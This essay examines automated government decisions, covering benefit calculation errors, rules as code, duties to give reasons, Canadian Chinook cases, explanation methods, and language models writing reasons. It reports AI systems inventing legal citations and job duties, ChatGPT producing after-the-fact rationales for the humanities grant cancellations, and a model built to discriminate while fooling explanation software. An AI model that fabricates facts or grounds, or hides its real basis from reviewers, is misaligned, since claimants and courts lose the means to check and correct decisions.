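According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's (2019) summary of the earlier High Court ruling, some claimants could keep £192 of their earnings in each monthly assessment period, and the benefit fell by 63% of anything above that. Suppose a claimant earns £1,000 a month and has an award large enough to cover the whole deduction. With one payday in each period, the deduction is £509.04 a month, or £1,018.08 over two months. If both wages arrive in the same period, the deduction is £1,139.04 in that period and zero in the next. The claimant is £120.96 worse off because the second month's £192 allowance went unused. They also have to budget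 for one month with very little benefit.

The High Court had ruled for the claimants because it read the regulations differently from the department. Hall explains in *UC and 'double payment' of wages* that the Court of Appeal accepted the department's reading but found it irrational not to provide another way of calculating these claimants' earnings. Comparing the program with the regulations would therefore not have revealed a fault.

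The mistakes in the two cases were almost opposite. Robodebt averaged income that the Act measured fortnight by fortnight, while Universal Credit assigned wages to the period in which they arrived, although spreading them over two periods would have been more accurate. A team that learned from Robodebt never to average could have made the Universal Credit error in *Johnson*.

Ministers said the ruling affected only "a small minority of claimants in very specific circumstances" (Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2020)), but the department still changed the rules. From 16 November 2020, it could move one of two monthly wages into a different assessment period if that gave a more accurate result (Osborne's *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*). When asked about compensation for earlier losses, a minister replied that the change would apply "in future" (StreetGuide's *Parliamentary Written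 Question* (2020)).

Claimants could still challenge earlier awards. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, the Upper Tribunal set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful, including two made before the Court of Appeal's judgment. The claimant had to go through two levels of tribunal to get this result, whereas a correction to the program applies to every later case at once.

### Open code, statute languages and tests

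One remedy is to publish the program alongside the law. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that every new budget proposal include a statement on whether it needs a change in the law. This requirement addresses the omission in the 2015 Cabinet proposal more directly.

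France published the source code of its income tax calculator in 2016. Researchers could not reproduce the official results with it because the tax administration had withheld other parts of the program. Publication is therefore useful only if it covers everything needed to run the calculation. Disclosure also does not force an agency to act on criticism. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, but the Australian government kept using it for more than two years.

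Advocates of "rules as code" want governments to produce an official machine-readable version of legislation, ideally while still drafting it. Coding a draft can expose missing definitions or conflicting clauses while Parliament can still fix them. OpenFisca, an open-source project that began in France in 2011, is a widely used tool for coding legislation. Its users write each tax or benefit rule as a formula and attach dates to the rates and thresholds, so the program can apply the law as it stood in a given month. Governments and researchers use it to build benefit calculators and estimate the effects of reforms.

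Denis Merigoux and colleagues developed the programming language Catala at the French research institute Inria to match the way statutes are written. A programmer and a lawyer go through the law together and place each piece of code beside the article it translates. The language lets them state a general rule once and attach exceptions to it later, in the same order as the statute. If two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict instead of silently choosing one. When the developers translated the French family benefits rules, they found a mistake in the official software. The French tax administration has since worked with Inria on moving its income tax calculation to Catala from an in-house language dating from about 1990.

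These tools make it much easier to see which reading of the law a program contains, but someone still has to choose the reading. Officials may also begin to treat the official code as the law itself and stop checking it against the statute. Courts interpret the statute, so an agency has to be able to change the code quickly after a ruling.

Lawyers can also write tests before programmers start. A lawyer works out from the Act what each of a set of imaginary claimants should receive, and the program must then produce the same answers. The worker with 13 fortnights of wages would be a good test for Robodebt, because the worker owes nothing under the Act but the program calculates a debt of A$2,600. Tribunal decisions can also supply test cases, and the Royal Commission recommended a system for bringing decisions that raise significant legal issues to senior officials' attention.

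A test of this kind would not have caught the problem in *Johnson*, because a lawyer who applied the regulations correctly would have reached the same harsh result as the program. But a realistic example with two paydays in one period might have shown policy staff the effect of their regulations. Agencies need examples that include irregular pay, missing records and people who move house, because a set of average claimants will not expose these faults.

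### Language models as translators

Language models can now write much of this code, which could make translation far cheaper. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), researchers had a model draft a rule from a single policy sentence and tested the rule on six cases the model had not seen. All five runs produced a rule that passed every case, three on the first attempt and two after the model fixed a small syntax error. This is encouraging, but a single sentence is far easier to translate than an Act whose definitions and exceptions are spread over hundreds of sections.

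Harder tasks have produced many more errors. *Know Your Limits* (2026) had models turn legal reasoning problems into code for a solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together. If the code failed, the researchers returned it with the error message, up to three times. They counted a result as invalid if the model still gave no usable code or its code contradicted the problem's premises.

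| Model | Wrong classifications | Invalid results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 25.5% | 0% |
| GPT | 39.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek | 54.7% | 23.6% |
| Llama | 63.2% | 28.7% |

These results date from June 2026, and newer models will probably do better. Claude produced no invalid code, so all of its mistakes came from programs that ran normally but gave the wrong answer. An agency that checked only whether the code ran would have missed all of them.

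*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment with four translations by a model from January 2024. Three were accepted as correct but turned out to be wrong. One of these involved distance from a satellite. The code measured distance only along the Earth's surface, so it would have put an object 400 kilometres up at zero distance from the ground directly below.

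Other errors come from the structure of legislation. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn legal text into structured code. The model's mistakes included missing cross-references, lost conditions and exceptions, and nested clauses flattened into a single level. A lost exception can determine whether a claimant receives a full award or nothing.

Asking a second model to review the code is not a reliable safeguard. *Hybrid AI Patterns* also tested reviewers on sets of rules with planted faults, such as a rule that can never apply because an earlier one always takes effect first. When each set had 64 rules, model reviews found the unreachable rule in only two or three of ten sets. Conventional software that analyses code without running it found every planted structural fault, but it cannot check whether a reachable rule matches the Act. An agency that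 uses models to draft code therefore still needs test answers that a lawyer has worked out independently.

### Terms that resist coding

Terms such as "reasonable", "good character" and "special circumstances" have no fixed content, so better translation into code will not help with them. Whoever applies them has to weigh facts that the drafters chose not to list. The PIP rules contain several such terms. A claimant counts as able to prepare food only if they can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, repeatedly and within a reasonable time.

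Terms about a person's state of mind are also hard to code. Australian law allowed the 10% penalty in Amato's case only if she had knowingly or recklessly given false information about her income, or had refused or failed to provide information the law required. The department added the penalty after she did not respond to letters and phone calls. A program can easily detect that someone has not replied, but that is weak evidence of recklessness when the letters have gone to an old address.

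In a safer design, a caseworker makes a finding on the difficult term, and the program records it and then calculates the consequences. This saves less money than full automation. The government can also replace the vague term with a number, as it did for the length of most new PIP awards. The new rule is then public, and people can object to it before it becomes code.

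## What counts as reasons, and whether a scoring model can supply them

A caseworker who finds that a claimant can cook safely, even though the claimant reports frequent burns, must usually explain why. Courts in several countries have set out what an adequate explanation must contain, but they developed these tests for officials who had reasons and might not have written them down. A scoring model produces a number, and someone must then work out what it means and whether it is relevant to the legal question.

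### The legal tests

In *Doody*, a 1993 English case about prison terms, the main purpose of reasons was to expose errors. The prisoners knew what crimes they had committed and how long the Home Secretary had decided they must serve, but not how he had decided on that length. Lord Mustill thought this left them virtually unable to find out whether he had made an error that a court could correct. The reasons can be short. In *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), a planning case, the House of Lords required only that a reader could understand why the decision-maker reached the result and what they concluded on the main points in dispute.

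The leading American case, *State Farm* (1983), concerned a general rule. The federal road safety agency had cancelled a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, because manufacturers planned to fit mostly belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court held this arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. It acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem or offers an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The explanation here mainly helps a court check how well the agency reasoned.

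Canada's Supreme Court has gone furthest in subjecting the reasons themselves to review. In *Vavilov* (2019), an official had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to parents who were Russian spies. The Court found the cancellation unreasonable and restated the law. A decision needs an internally coherent chain of analysis, and the facts and the law must justify it. Where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must have justified the outcome, not merely reached one that could be justified. Meurrens's *Judicial Review of Study Permit Refusals* describes how the Federal Court applies this "culture of justification" to visa officers. Because officers face so many applications, they can write briefly, but they must explain the result in view of the key facts and respond to what the applicant submitted.

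Under Article 41 of the EU Charter, reasons must let the person see why the authority acted and let a court review the decision. The Court of Justice has treated reasons as more important when the authority has wide discretion, because a judge can then review little else. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening air passengers' data, the Court warned that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, and could deprive that person of an effective remedy.

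All of these tests apply to the decision about the person, so an agency could describe its model accurately and still fail every one.

### Why courts distrust late reasons

Officials often want to improve their reasons once someone sues. Sales explains that even an official acting in good faith may shape the new explanation to meet the challenge. Late reasons are also unfair to a claimant who has prepared a case against the original ones, and accepting them would weaken officials' incentive to think before deciding. In *Ermakov* (1996), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a council replace the reason in its letter to a homeless applicant with a different one in its evidence. Since *Chenery* (1943), American courts have judged agencies on the grounds they gave when they made the decision.

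A reason can also be prompt and well written but untrue. In 2019, the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Secretary had said the data would help enforce voting rights law, but the record showed that he had wanted the question for other reasons and had looked for a department to request it. The Court called the explanation contrived. Courts rarely have enough evidence to reach this conclusion.

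The rule against late reasons has exceptions. According to Sales, English courts have considered explanations in later letters when the official gave none at first, and have sometimes let a decision stand because adequate reasons arrived before the hearing. He thinks courts should in principle be more open to late reasons when automated systems are used, since producing reasons on the spot may slow those systems down. But he thinks courts should scrutinise such reasons carefully, especially when the responsible official cannot explain the system's output.

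An explanation produced after a decision is easier to accept if it describes how the decision was made. An agency that has kept the exact model and the claimant's data can work out a year later how much each fact contributed to the score, and its explanation will describe a calculation that took place. If an official instead accepted a high score without opening the file and later finds a bank statement that would have justified the refusal, the statement may be excellent evidence, but it played no part in the decision.

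### The Chinook cases

Canadian courts have the most developed case law on reasons that officials prepare with software. Chinook is a tool built on Microsoft Excel that displays information from the main case system of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) in a more convenient form. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, note that officers also use it to prepare reasons. IRCC maintains that Chinook contains no AI and does not recommend outcomes. Its *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) reports an efficiency gain of 18–30% and describes the department's analytics and automation systems as separate from Chinook.

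The first important challenge failed at the Federal Court of Canada in *Haghshenas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). An officer at the embassy in Ankara had refused an Iranian applicant a work permit because he doubted that the man would leave the country once his authorised stay was over. The applicant argued that the decision was based on artificial intelligence. Justice Brown found that an officer had made it and called the use of AI "irrelevant" to whether the decision was fair and reasonable.

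The ruling is weaker guidance on AI than this suggests. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* points out that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works and that the government did not rebut the applicant's claims about it. The judge accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, although the department describes Chinook as a spreadsheet.

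In *Raja*, later the same year, the applicant complained that Chinook let officers extract information and generate notes too quickly for a fair assessment. He lost because he had no evidence that the tool had led the officer to miss a key consideration or had deprived the applicant of a hearing.

Applicants have done much better by attacking the reasons. Farshid Safarian, an industrial engineer, wanted to study for a master's degree in business. An officer refused him, finding his plan unreasonable because his earlier studies were in an unrelated field and his employer's letter promised a promotion without mentioning a raise. Most of the officer's notes were stock phrases that Chinook appeared to have generated. In the Federal Court of Canada's *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Grammond had no objection to stock phrases if the court could follow the reasoning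 and be satisfied that the officer had considered the facts. He found the officer's reasoning illogical and set the refusal aside. Pax Law's *Exposing the Pitfalls of Boilerplate Statements* notes that he also criticised the practice of government lawyers supplying better reasons than the officer had given.

The applicant in *Khosravi* planned to build and run a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran, and explained why she needed the course. The officer answered with three sentences that the Federal Court of Canada said "frequently recur in similar decisions". Justice Grammond again set the refusal aside. He warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application, but he did not find that Chinook had caused the problem in this case.

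In the Federal Court of Canada's *Mehrara v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), an officer doubted the logic of an applicant's study plan even though she had explained how it followed from her degree, work and business plans. Justice Battista held that the officer had to explain why the conclusion was preferable to this detailed evidence. He found no fettering of discretion and no sufficient connection between the Chinook software and the mistake, though he questioned the routine deletion of material that the software produces. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an applicant may learn "not much at all" about the software.

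Judges have continued to follow this approach. In a later case, an officer wrote that the purpose of a student's visit was "not consistent with a temporary stay", and the Federal Court of Canada found that the officer had not engaged at all with the student's reasons for wanting to study in Canada. The same sentence might have been adequate for an applicant who had offered no reasons.

A court that follows these cases only has to compare the application with the refusal. This takes little effort, needs no access to source code and reveals careless use of templates, but it cannot reveal that an officer refused because of a warning on the screen and then wrote a tailored paragraph about the study plan. Language models make such paragraphs much easier to produce. An applicant who suspects this has to prove what effect the software had, but the necessary information is often unavailable, as Karas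 (2026) observes in *AI and accountability*. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* raises the question of whether a 2025 ruling is a step towards requiring "clear evidence" about the use of AI, which would make the applicant's position even harder.

### A right to an explanation of the score

Under EU data protection law, people can ask about the software directly. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had rated her as not creditworthy by automated means. Yet the information the firm sent her showed a very good credit standing, and the firm explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

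A federal court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the firm had complied, although the firm had sent nothing more. The customer went back to court, where an expert listed what she needed, including the data used about her, the formula, the value the firm had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the answers, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

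In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, and must be able to understand which of their data the system used. A firm cannot withhold the explanation because the calculation is complex, but it also cannot just send a formula or describe every step, since neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The firm also had to account for any difference between the score it had disclosed to the customer and the one that led to her being refused.

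The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, one that states what produced the output. A plausible story about creditworthy people in general would not be enough. But the judges did not adopt the expert's list, so a customer may still find it hard to check whether the explanation is true.

Trade secrets make this harder. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A firm that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case. The customer may still never see the formula, and has to rely on a judge or regulator who can understand it. Sales expects English judges to need similar arrangements, with restricted access to code and more expert evidence, and warns that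 these will take time and money.

The same right applies to public agencies when they make significant decisions by solely automated means. After *SCHUFA*, this can include producing a score on which someone else draws strongly. A phone company can turn down a customer for almost any reason that is not discriminatory, so an honest account of its scoring gives her nearly all the information she could use. But a benefits agency may refuse a claim only on grounds that the legislation allows, so it must also explain why the law permits the refusal.

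### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation if an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The list covers systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits and systems that help to examine asylum and visa applications, but it has no category for ordinary tax assessments.

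This right could partly fill the gap in the Chinook cases, because an applicant would not have to prove what the software did before asking about its role. Chinook itself would probably fall outside the Act if it is only a spreadsheet. The right also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Before the Act was adopted, AlgoSoc questioned what the right would add to the GDPR but concluded that it could still be useful. Its clearest addition is to cover decisions in which an official takes a real part.

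It is uncertain when people can start to use Article 86 of the AI Act. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but 2 December 2027 for the rules on listed high-risk systems. Article 86 is not postponed, but the article that classifies systems as high-risk is. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

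What counts as "meaningful" is also unsettled. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. An agency that wrote "our system rated your application high-risk and an officer agreed" would describe the system's role but give the applicant nothing to dispute.

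### How to explain a score

The simplest scoring model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the claimant, each w is a weight fitted to past cases, and b is a starting value. Fact i moves the score by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) compared with a reference claimant whose value for that fact is rᵢ.

Take an invented case. A law grants a hardship payment to anyone who cannot meet essential living costs. The agency refuses every application that scores 60 or more on a model fitted to past refusals:

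score = 30 + 8 × (moves in the last two years) + 4 × (earlier claims)

A claimant who has moved three times and claimed twice before scores 30 + 24 + 8 = 62, so the agency refuses the claim. A reference claimant with one move and one earlier claim scores 42. Anyone can check by hand that the moves account for 16 points of the difference and the earlier claims for 4.

More complex models also respond to combinations. Suppose the model adds 6 points when someone has moved at least three times and claimed at least twice. The claimant now scores 68, and neither fact alone produced the extra 6 points. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members, offer a way to share them out. For a model with n facts, the share of fact i is:

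φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other facts, and |S| is the number of facts in S. In the simplest version, v(S) is the score when the facts in S have the claimant's values and all others have the reference values. This is equivalent to changing the reference claimant into the real one, one fact at a time, and averaging each fact's effect over every possible order.

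| Order of changes | Effect of moves | Effect of earlier claims |
|---|---|---|
| Moves first | 58 − 42 = 16 | 68 − 58 = 10 |
| Earlier claims first | 68 − 46 = 22 | 46 − 42 = 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 19 | 7 |

The two values add up to 26, the whole difference between 68 and 42. This is an advantage over less exact methods because it leaves no part of the score unexplained.

But the answer depends on the reference. If the agency compares the claimant with someone in temporary housing who has moved three times and claimed once, the moves contribute nothing and the earlier claim contributes 10 points. The apparent main reason changes even though the model, the claimant and the refusal stay the same. An agency should therefore fix its reference group in advance and disclose it. The values can also be hard to calculate exactly, because 30 facts have more than a billion combinations, so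 software usually estimates them or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

A Shapley value also does not prove that a model is free of discrimination. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer could build a model that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial ones that common explanation software generates, so the explanations pointed to innocuous factors. A vendor that supplies both the model and the explanations could do this.

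A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing up the score. It identifies the smallest change in the facts that would have flipped the outcome:

choose x′ to minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the claimant's facts, x′ the altered facts, f the outcome and d a measure of how much the two sets of facts differ. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in 2017 as a way to inform people without disclosing the model. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests that such information may satisfy the GDPR.

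In the invented case, either of two changes would have led the agency to pay. With two moves instead of three, the claimant would have scored 30 + 16 + 8 = 54. With one earlier claim instead of two, the score would have been 30 + 24 + 4 = 58. The 6-point addition would not have applied in either case. The agency could truthfully tell the claimant that one fewer move would have changed the result, or that one fewer claim would have. Which explanation appears in the letter depends on how a programmer chose to compare a move with a claim.

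Either sentence might help a claimant. For example, one who had in fact moved only twice could correct the record and get the money. But neither sentence concerns whether the claimant can meet essential living costs, which is the only legal test. The letter would explain the model correctly but give no legal ground for the refusal. It would also be good evidence against the agency, because the agency admits in it that irrelevant facts decided the case.

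### Explaining a model and justifying a decision

An explanation of a model connects its inputs to its output, while a justification connects the facts of the case to a legal ground. The agency in the invented case could have written that the claimant's savings cover the living costs. That would be a proper ground if true, but nobody had looked at the savings before refusing the claim, so it would be an after-the-fact reason. An agency needs a legal ground that the evidence supports and that led to the decision.

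Some European legal scholars think the existing standard for explaining human decisions is enough for decisions made with AI. Danish law requires an authority to set out the main grounds of its decision, German law requires the essential facts and legal reasons, and French law requires a written account of both where reasons are due. Nobody expects the authority to describe a caseworker's brain activity. If a parent's claim for care costs fails because the child's illness is not "serious", the parent needs to know what the law means by serious and why this illness falls short. The mathematics of the program used in the decision would not help them. A single standard also keeps the agency responsible whatever tools it uses, and stops it from offering technical detail in place of reasons.

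This is right about what the parent should receive, but the comparison with a brain fails when someone doubts that the reasons are true. Danish law requires the grounds to be truthful. A court can look at an official's notes, and sometimes question the official, to find out what led to the refusal. For a scoring model, the equivalent evidence is the data and the calculation. One proposal from this school would have a senior official choose between a human's draft decision and a machine's without knowing which was which. This could show whether the machine's drafts are as convincing as a caseworker's, but not whether either draft reflected how the result was reached. An official who then examined the evidence and adopted the reasons could still properly sign them.

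Others want additional standards for automated systems, such as the rights in the GDPR and the AI Act. Sales suggests that courts look beyond the agency's letter and ask whether the official considered if each input has an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision. They could also ask how accurate the system is in live use, how important facts outside the model are, and how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction. The agency in the invented case would fail on the first question, because the number of times someone has moved has no obvious link to whether they can pay for food. An agency might wrongly treat good answers about its system as a substitute for reasons in the individual case. As an extra check, though, courts could use these questions to find faults that a well-written letter conceals.

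The strictest position would allow only models that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She also disputed that opaque models are generally more accurate on structured data, such as the fields of a form. In her best-known example, three short rules using age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in American courts.

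This is a strong argument about procurement, since an agency has little reason to buy a model it cannot explain if a readable one performs about as well. The argument is harder to extend to letters and medical reports, where the useful models are large. Readability may not help users spot mistakes either. In experiments on predicting apartment prices with 3,800 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that participants who could see a simple model's workings were less able to correct its large errors, apparently because they had too much to look at. A readable model may also fail to supply lawful reasons, as the first version of the invented hardship model is fully readable but provides no lawful reason to refuse anyone.

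A score can serve as a reason when the law sets which facts count and how much, as the PIP regulations do. A caseworker who tells a claimant how many points they scored for each activity, and why, has given the legal ground for the decision, because the regulations base entitlement on those points. A model fitted to past awards might reach the same total in most cases, but its weights would only describe how officials tended to decide.

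Some laws require a prediction, such as whether a visitor will leave when their visa ends. A score based on past overstays is then relevant evidence, if the law permits the use of its inputs. But an officer cannot use the score to answer an applicant who explains, as the applicant in *Khosravi* did, that she has land, a business plan and a reason to go home. The officer has to address that explanation and, if the score still decided the outcome, should acknowledge this in the reasons.

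## Reasons drafted by language models

A scoring model gives an official a number to explain, while a language model can also write the explanation. Given a claimant's file and a chosen outcome, it can produce a page in seconds that cites the right regulation, mentions a hospital letter from the file and supports a refusal. It can usually write an equally fluent page supporting an award from the same file, so neither page is evidence of why the agency decided as it did.

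The risk depends on who decided the outcome, and when. If a caseworker reads the file, makes the findings and uses a model only to put them into clear prose, the letter will state the real grounds as long as the caseworker removes anything the model has added. It is harder to be sure of this when the model reads the file, recommends an outcome and drafts reasons for the caseworker to sign. In the worst arrangement, an official decides for some other reason, such as a high score or a superior's instruction, and then has a model write a justification. Courts usually recognise such after-the-fact reasons by their late date, but a model can write them before the decision letter goes out.

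### The humanities grants

The most detailed court findings so far on AI-generated reasons concern the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an American federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (May 2026), McMahon, the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, described how officials had chosen which grants to cancel.

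Presidential orders had told agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities rated its existing grants high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection with DEI. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the President's office, then took over. Neither had worked in government or grant-making. One of them, Justin Fox, searched for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable".

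Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be fewer than 120 characters and begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications.

This format practically ensured that the explanation came after the answer. A language model writes text in order, and each word depends on the words before it, so an explanation that follows "Yes" cannot have helped produce that answer unless the model first worked through the question in hidden text. The words "at all" also set the threshold so low that almost any link would meet it, as several rationales in the judgment show.

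| Project | Part of the rationale for a "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It celebrates the "historic architecture and culture" of the period |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Displaying a whale skeleton at a whaling museum | It creates an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Digitising old Boston Pops concert broadcasts | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
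| A history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes | A summary of the project, followed by "#DEI" |

Other rationales were easier to follow and legally more damaging. A documentary about a massacre of Black Americans in Colfax, Louisiana, was classified as DEI because the event had "significantly impacted Black civil rights". A discussion series on Chinese American veterans was also classified as DEI, but a programme on war literature for veterans and others in West Texas was not.

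Congress had given power over NEH grants to the agency's chair. Nobody told Michael McDonald, the acting chair, that ChatGPT had written the rationales in the spreadsheet he received. He urged DOGE to spare projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but acknowledged in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. DOGE rejected his recommendation. McDonald later agreed under oath that some of the rationales lawyers showed him did not support cancellation.

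The letters to grant holders did not contain these rationales, which the government had recorded in spreadsheets. Fox sent nearly identical notices over McDonald's typed name. One version claimed that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and "materially fails to comply" with its terms, though nobody had checked whether any recipient had broken them. The spreadsheets marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as related to DEI, a criterion that the letters did not mention. The plaintiffs obtained the full material only after McMahon ruled in December 2025 that the government's record was incomplete.

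McMahon held the cancellations unlawful on three grounds:

- They violated the First Amendment, because the government had penalised views it associated with DEI and grants it associated with the previous administration.
- They violated the equal protection guarantee in the Fifth Amendment, because the government had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose grants.
- DOGE had no statutory authority to decide which grants to end.

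The judge did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear them and because those claims would not have given the plaintiffs any further relief. The judgment therefore does not settle whether generated reasons can meet the *State Farm* test, and some press reports are wrong to state that the ruling rested on arbitrariness.

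The ruling is clearer about responsibility. The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was attributable to ChatGPT. McMahon answered that the classifications were the government's own, because officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the output. Fox had called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not identify any grant he had spared because he disagreed with a rationale.

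She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices but did not require it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the appeal was still pending in late August. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) describes a separate appeal by the plaintiffs over the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

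### Invented judgments and invented duties

Most rationales in the grants case were poor arguments about real projects. Language models can also invent the sources and facts an argument depends on, and a decision in India may contain an example.

The company KMG Wires declared an income of 3.09 crore rupees (30.9 million) for one tax year, and the tax authority assessed it at 27.91 crore. The Bombay High Court's order, which Tax Heal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces in full, describes two additions that account for the difference. The larger one, 22.66 crore, treated loans from the company's directors as income. The tax officer used the highest balance of the loans, including money already owed when the year began, and cited three judgments that do not exist to support this. The company's lawyer told the court that several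 High Courts had decided the opposite.

The officer added the other 2.16 crore because a supplier had supposedly not answered an official notice about its sales to the company. The supplier had answered 19 days before the assessment, confirming the sales with about 100 pages of documents.

In October 2025, the court set the assessment aside for unfair procedure. The officer had ignored the supplier's evidence, had not notified the company that he might treat the loans as income, and had not shown how he calculated the figure. The assessment would have failed for these reasons even if its three citations had been genuine. The judges remarked that people now rely heavily on AI results and that officials must verify such results before using them. But they did not find that AI had produced the citations, and left it to the officer to show where they came from.

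The department told the court that it had corrected the references, but maintained that the addition was right. If an official keeps a conclusion after losing every authority cited for it, the official probably did not reach it from those authorities. The court required a new assessment, after a hearing, that dealt with all the company's submissions. It also required at least seven days' notice of any judgment the officer meant to rely on, which gives the company time to look it up.

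*When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), a newspaper column by a Canadian lawyer, recounts the Toronto Star's report on the Canadian case. Kémy Adé, an immunologist at McMaster University, applied for permanent residence. In February 2026, the immigration department refused her because her job duties did not match the work experience she had claimed. But some of the duties in the refusal letter were invented. She had never wired control circuits or built robot panels, or claimed to have done so.

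In the letter, the department disclosed that it had used generative AI in processing the application and that an officer had verified all generated content. This is believed to be the first Canadian immigration refusal with such a notice. The department denied using generative AI to make or recommend the decision, according to the newspaper's report, which haroldbasset quoted in the Slashdot post *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. Adé's lawyer asked how any human could have read the description and thought it matched his client. The department reopened the file at his request.

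Adé's lawyer believes that the AI invented the duties. That is the most likely explanation, but text from another applicant's file could have had the same effect, and nobody has published what the officer saw. Adé did not need to know which explanation was right, because the refusal rested on a fact that appeared nowhere in her application, and that made it unreasonable under *Vavilov* whatever software the department used. An applicant would find it much harder to spot a generated description that was only slightly wrong, such as one that left out the duty that qualified her.

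The notice also shows the limits of disclosure. It was useful because she learned from it that a machine might have caused the mistake. But the department had in effect certified a check that either did not happen or did not work.

### Nevada's draft rulings

Under Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, a language model would routinely draft the reasons for rulings. According to the press reports that Pasquale quotes, the model uses the hearing transcript and the documents in evidence to write an analysis and a recommendation. The referee signs and issues the ruling if they agree with it. Otherwise, the referee revises it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy.

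Investigating every disagreement could reveal faults in the model, but it also means that only disagreeing creates work and draws attention. To find out whether its referees were reading the evidence, a department would also have to investigate a sample of the agreements.

Mistakes of fact are especially serious here because the Nevada court that hears the next appeal cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If the model misreports what a witness said and the referee signs the decision, the claimant may be unable to get the error corrected. Nevada does not appear to have published any results, such as how often referees changed the drafts or how often claimants overturned the resulting decisions.

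### Experiments on faithful reasoning

A referee might trust a draft more if the model had also written out its reasoning step by step, in what researchers call a chain of thought. To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers change something that influences the answer and check whether it appears in the text.

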